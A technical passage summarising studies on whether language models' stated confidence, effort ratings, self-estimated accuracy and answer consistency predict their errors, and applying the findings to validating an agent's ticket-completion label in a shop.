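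### Asking about effort as well as confidence

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other self-ratings predict mistakes better than confidence does. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks, from debugging code to recognising emotions, and filled in a JSON form with each answer. Besides confidence, they rated six things from 1 to 10: the effort they had spent, their understanding of the task, their ability to do it, how pleasant it was, whether it helped their goals and how it affected their self-esteem. The study treated these ratings only as possible predictors and did not assume that a model has goals or feelings. The models rated confidence last so that it couldn't influence the other ratings.

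Ratings of effort and ability were usually the best predictors of failure, while ratings of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem were of little use. On the standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points.

These gains are somewhat flattering because the researchers identified the best rating after seeing the results. A developer who always used effort would gain less. Averaged over 17 overlapping categories of task, confidence had an AUROC of 0.664 and effort 0.682. The categories also differed:

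| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Ability, where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 |
| Following a procedure, such as programming | 0.681 | 0.769 | – |
| Questions with an objective answer | 0.685 | 0.736 | – |
| Questions of subjective judgement | 0.610 | 0.630 | – |

Effort ratings generally worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while ability or confidence ratings worked best on tasks that required recall. None of the tasks involved a self-label about a live conversation, but `user_state` resembles the subjective questions, on which no rating worked well.

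Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings. The researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, reversed effort so that low effort meant likely success, and subtracted the model's accuracy. On the hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's confidence overestimated its accuracy by 20 points, while its reversed effort rating overestimated it by 6. For Gemini 3 Flash, the overestimates were 34 and 9 points. The main reason is that 37.3% of all confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, while only 6.0% of effort ratings were at their most optimistic value.

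However, an effort rating of 5 isn't a forecast of a 50% chance of success. Ratings near the middle of a scale will look less optimistic than ratings near the top whatever they measure, which helps only when models often fail. On the standard tasks, Claude's effort rating was 17 points too pessimistic, while its confidence rating was only 3 points too pessimistic. The gains in AUROC are the better reason to add an effort field because they don't depend on converting ratings to percentages.

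Averaging all seven ratings lowered AUROC by 7 to 12 points compared with confidence alone. Statistical models that weighted each rating using past outcomes raised it by 3 to 17 points, so a team needs a record of outcomes to benefit from several ratings.

Models didn't always act on their own ratings. When Claude could decline a hard question after rating the effort it would take, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28.2% to 39.4%. Gemini's rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%, although its ratings were informative. The shop's software should therefore apply the cut-off instead of leaving the decision to the model.

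### Estimating reliability from experience

A developer might also ask a model how reliable it usually is at a particular kind of task. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, tested this with 18 models. Each went through 50 sessions of 50 questions drawn from 20 academic subjects. A simulated user reacted to each answer, but the reaction could be wrong or too vague to interpret. The model then estimated its accuracy in each subject. The score is:

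score = 1 − average of |estimated accuracy − actual accuracy| across subjects

| Model | Actual accuracy | Score for always guessing 50% | Estimate without a history | Estimate from the history | Repeating supplied figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 0.582 | 0.742 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 0.589 | 0.719 | 0.821 | 1.000 |
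| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.414 | 1.000 |

All 18 models repeated their true accuracy figures exactly when given them, but 15 estimated their accuracy less well with the history than without it. Before seeing the history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by an average of about 68 points, although it was right over 90% of the time.

Wrong and missing feedback explain much of the problem. In a separate test with correct labels for 398 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, the scores fell to 0.715 and 0.760. A program that counted positive reactions in each subject averaged 0.852 over the 18 models. Correcting the wrong labels raised its average to 0.886, and filling in the missing ones as well raised it to 1.000.

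For 14 of the 18 models, applying one overall average of the feedback to every subject beat the statistical methods that estimated each subject separately. The overall average can be close to the truth on average, but it can't show which subjects need checking. Detailed profiles did not reliably predict future performance either. In a smaller experiment, accuracy on the first four questions in a subject predicted accuracy on the next four better than the overall average did in only two of six setups.

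A customer's "ok thanks" is unreliable feedback, so the shop should calculate the agent's success rate from its order database and, if the model needs the figure, include it in the context.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Software can also estimate confidence from how much a model's answers vary. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether answers stay the same when something irrelevant in the context changes:

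1. The model answers a question 30 times.
2. It answers 30 more times with a harmless sentence in front. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" precedes a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace.
3. The software measures how far the two sets of answers differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the result from 1.

The table compares the result, called cross-contextual consistency, with stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, and agreement across rephrased questions. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 16 models.

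| Test | Stated confidence | Same prompt | Rephrased question | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
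| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Stated confidence performed about as well as guessing on every test. It did better in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used different models and questions. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that either result applies to a new form.

Rephrasing the question worked slightly worse than repeating it, possibly because a rephrasing can change the meaning. No method worked well on the statistics questions, and the models gave the same wrong answer to many of them every time. Agreement between answers can't reveal such errors. It would also miss a wrong `complete` label that the agent's earlier messages cause on every run.

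The full method takes 60 calls for each question. Using fewer calls gives a smaller benefit. For data extracted from business documents, *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.744 for agreement between five answers, at five times the cost. It attributes many of the remaining errors to problems the model couldn't detect, such as faulty text recognition. A tool reply that leaves out the word "draft" has the same effect, because the model can't detect the omission.

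Asking for confidence in different ways can also show whether a confidence score is meaningful. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. In the last of these, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0. The pairwise correlations between the three measures were only 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247.

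If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and passing scores zero, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had rated at 90 or more for confidence. Larger models can be more consistent. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues replaced the numbers with phrases, agreement between the numerical and verbal confidence ratings was 0.95 for GPT 5.2 mini and 0.94 for Claude.

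### What an accepted label is worth

Suppose the shop has 100 tickets, of which 30 are truly complete. The model returns `complete` for 95% of those 30 and for 70% of the other 70. The software therefore closes 28.5 complete tickets and 49 incomplete ones. Only 37% of the closed tickets are complete, compared with 30% if the software had closed tickets at random.

In general, if b is the share of tickets that are complete (the base rate), t the share of complete tickets labelled `complete`, and f the share of incomplete tickets labelled `complete`:

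share of accepted tickets that are complete = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose the shop adds an independent test, such as a database lookup, that passes 95% of complete tickets and catches 90% of incomplete ones. The software accepts a ticket only if it has the required label and passes the test.

| Complete tickets out of 100 | Accepted on the label | Share of these complete | Accepted on label and test | Share of these complete |
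|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.5 | 13% | 15.3 | 59% |
| 30 | 77.5 | 37% | 32.0 | 85% |
| 60 | 85.0 | 67% | 57.0 | 95% |
| 90 | 92.5 | 92% | 81.9 | 99% |

The same label looks poor on hard work and excellent on easy work. In the last row, 92% of accepted tickets are complete, but so are 90% of all tickets, and the label still accepts seven of the ten incomplete ones.

The label adds little to the test. With 30 complete tickets, 80% of the tickets that pass the test would be complete, and also requiring the label raises this only to 85%. The 85% figure assumes that the test and the label make mistakes independently. If the test were a second model that read the same transcript and passed 80% of the 49 wrongly labelled tickets, only 41% of the accepted tickets would be complete. Such shared errors are likely because agents tend to overestimate their success.

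A confidence cut-off can help if it removes a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones. Suppose the shop accepts `complete` only with a confidence of at least 0.9. If this keeps 60% of the 28.5 right labels and 60% of the 49 wrong ones, the share of accepted labels that are right stays at 37%. If it keeps 80% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 54%.

### What recalibration can repair

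If every accepted label in the first example had a confidence of 0.9, recalibration would lower them all to 0.37, which corrects the average level but not the ranking. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), covers both. For forecasts grouped by stated probability, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + ō(1 − ō)

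When answers are grouped by their stated probability, the Brier score can be split into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when some groups are much more accurate than others. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Recalibration reduces calibration error but can't add resolution.

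Ghosh and colleagues measured the parts on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. They had already recalibrated the stated confidence.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier reading the activations | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

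Agreement had the worst calibration but the best overall score, because its resolution was twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, it never exceeded 0.50, so with the shop's cut-off of 0.7, every answer in those nine would go to a person.

A correction also goes out of date. If the share of complete tickets rises from 30% to 60%, the same `complete` label is right 67% of the time, so the corrected score of 0.37 is far too low. A new model or prompt can also change t and f. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports how a correction fitted mainly to grade-school mathematics performed on harder problems. With 500 labelled examples from the easier set, the correction reduced a Llama model's error from 0.247 to 0.235. With 1,000, the error was 0.249, slightly worse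 than with no correction.

Refitting confidence scores to a new setting may not take much data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which about 50 labelled examples from the new setting restored most of the calibration. This works when the scores still rank labels by how likely they are to be correct and only the level of the scores is wrong. If the ranking has deteriorated too, users need a different signal.

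### Validating one field before use

The shop could validate `task_status`, along with a confidence question that refers only to that label, as follows.

1. **Collect outcomes.** Save the full context of recent tickets and use the order database to establish whether each was complete when the model labelled it. A random sample gives the base rate, but if 95% of tickets are complete, 200 of them will include only about ten failures. The shop can add older failures to measure f. Even if the model labels none of 60 incomplete tickets `complete`, the true f could still be about 5%.

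2. **Repeat runs.** Request the form at least three times with the same context. If the label often changes, treat disagreement between runs as a reason to look up the order.

3. **Vary the wording.** Ask for confidence as a number and as a phrase, add an effort rating, reverse the list of labels and put a harmless sentence in front. Choose the best version on half of the tickets and measure its performance on the other half, since the winner of several trials will look better than it is.

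4. **Measure discrimination.** Calculate t and f separately. Then calculate the AUROC of the confidence score among tickets labelled `complete`, because these are the only ones that a cut-off could stop the software from closing. If the score can't separate right labels from wrong ones here, leave it out of the decision.

5. **Set the threshold by the cost of each error.** After recalibration, let p be the probability that a ticket is complete, A the cost of wrongly closing one and B the cost of checking one by hand. Closing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, so it is cheaper than checking when p is above 1 − B/A. If a wrongly closed ticket costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.95. In the table of accepted tickets, the label alone never reaches it. The label and the test together just reach it when 60 of the 100 tickets are complete, and pass it comfortably when 90 are.

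6. **Check again after a change.** A new model, prompt or mix of tickets calls for newly checked outcomes. Fifty may be enough to correct the level of the confidence score, but the shop will need more to find out whether f has risen or the ranking has become worse.
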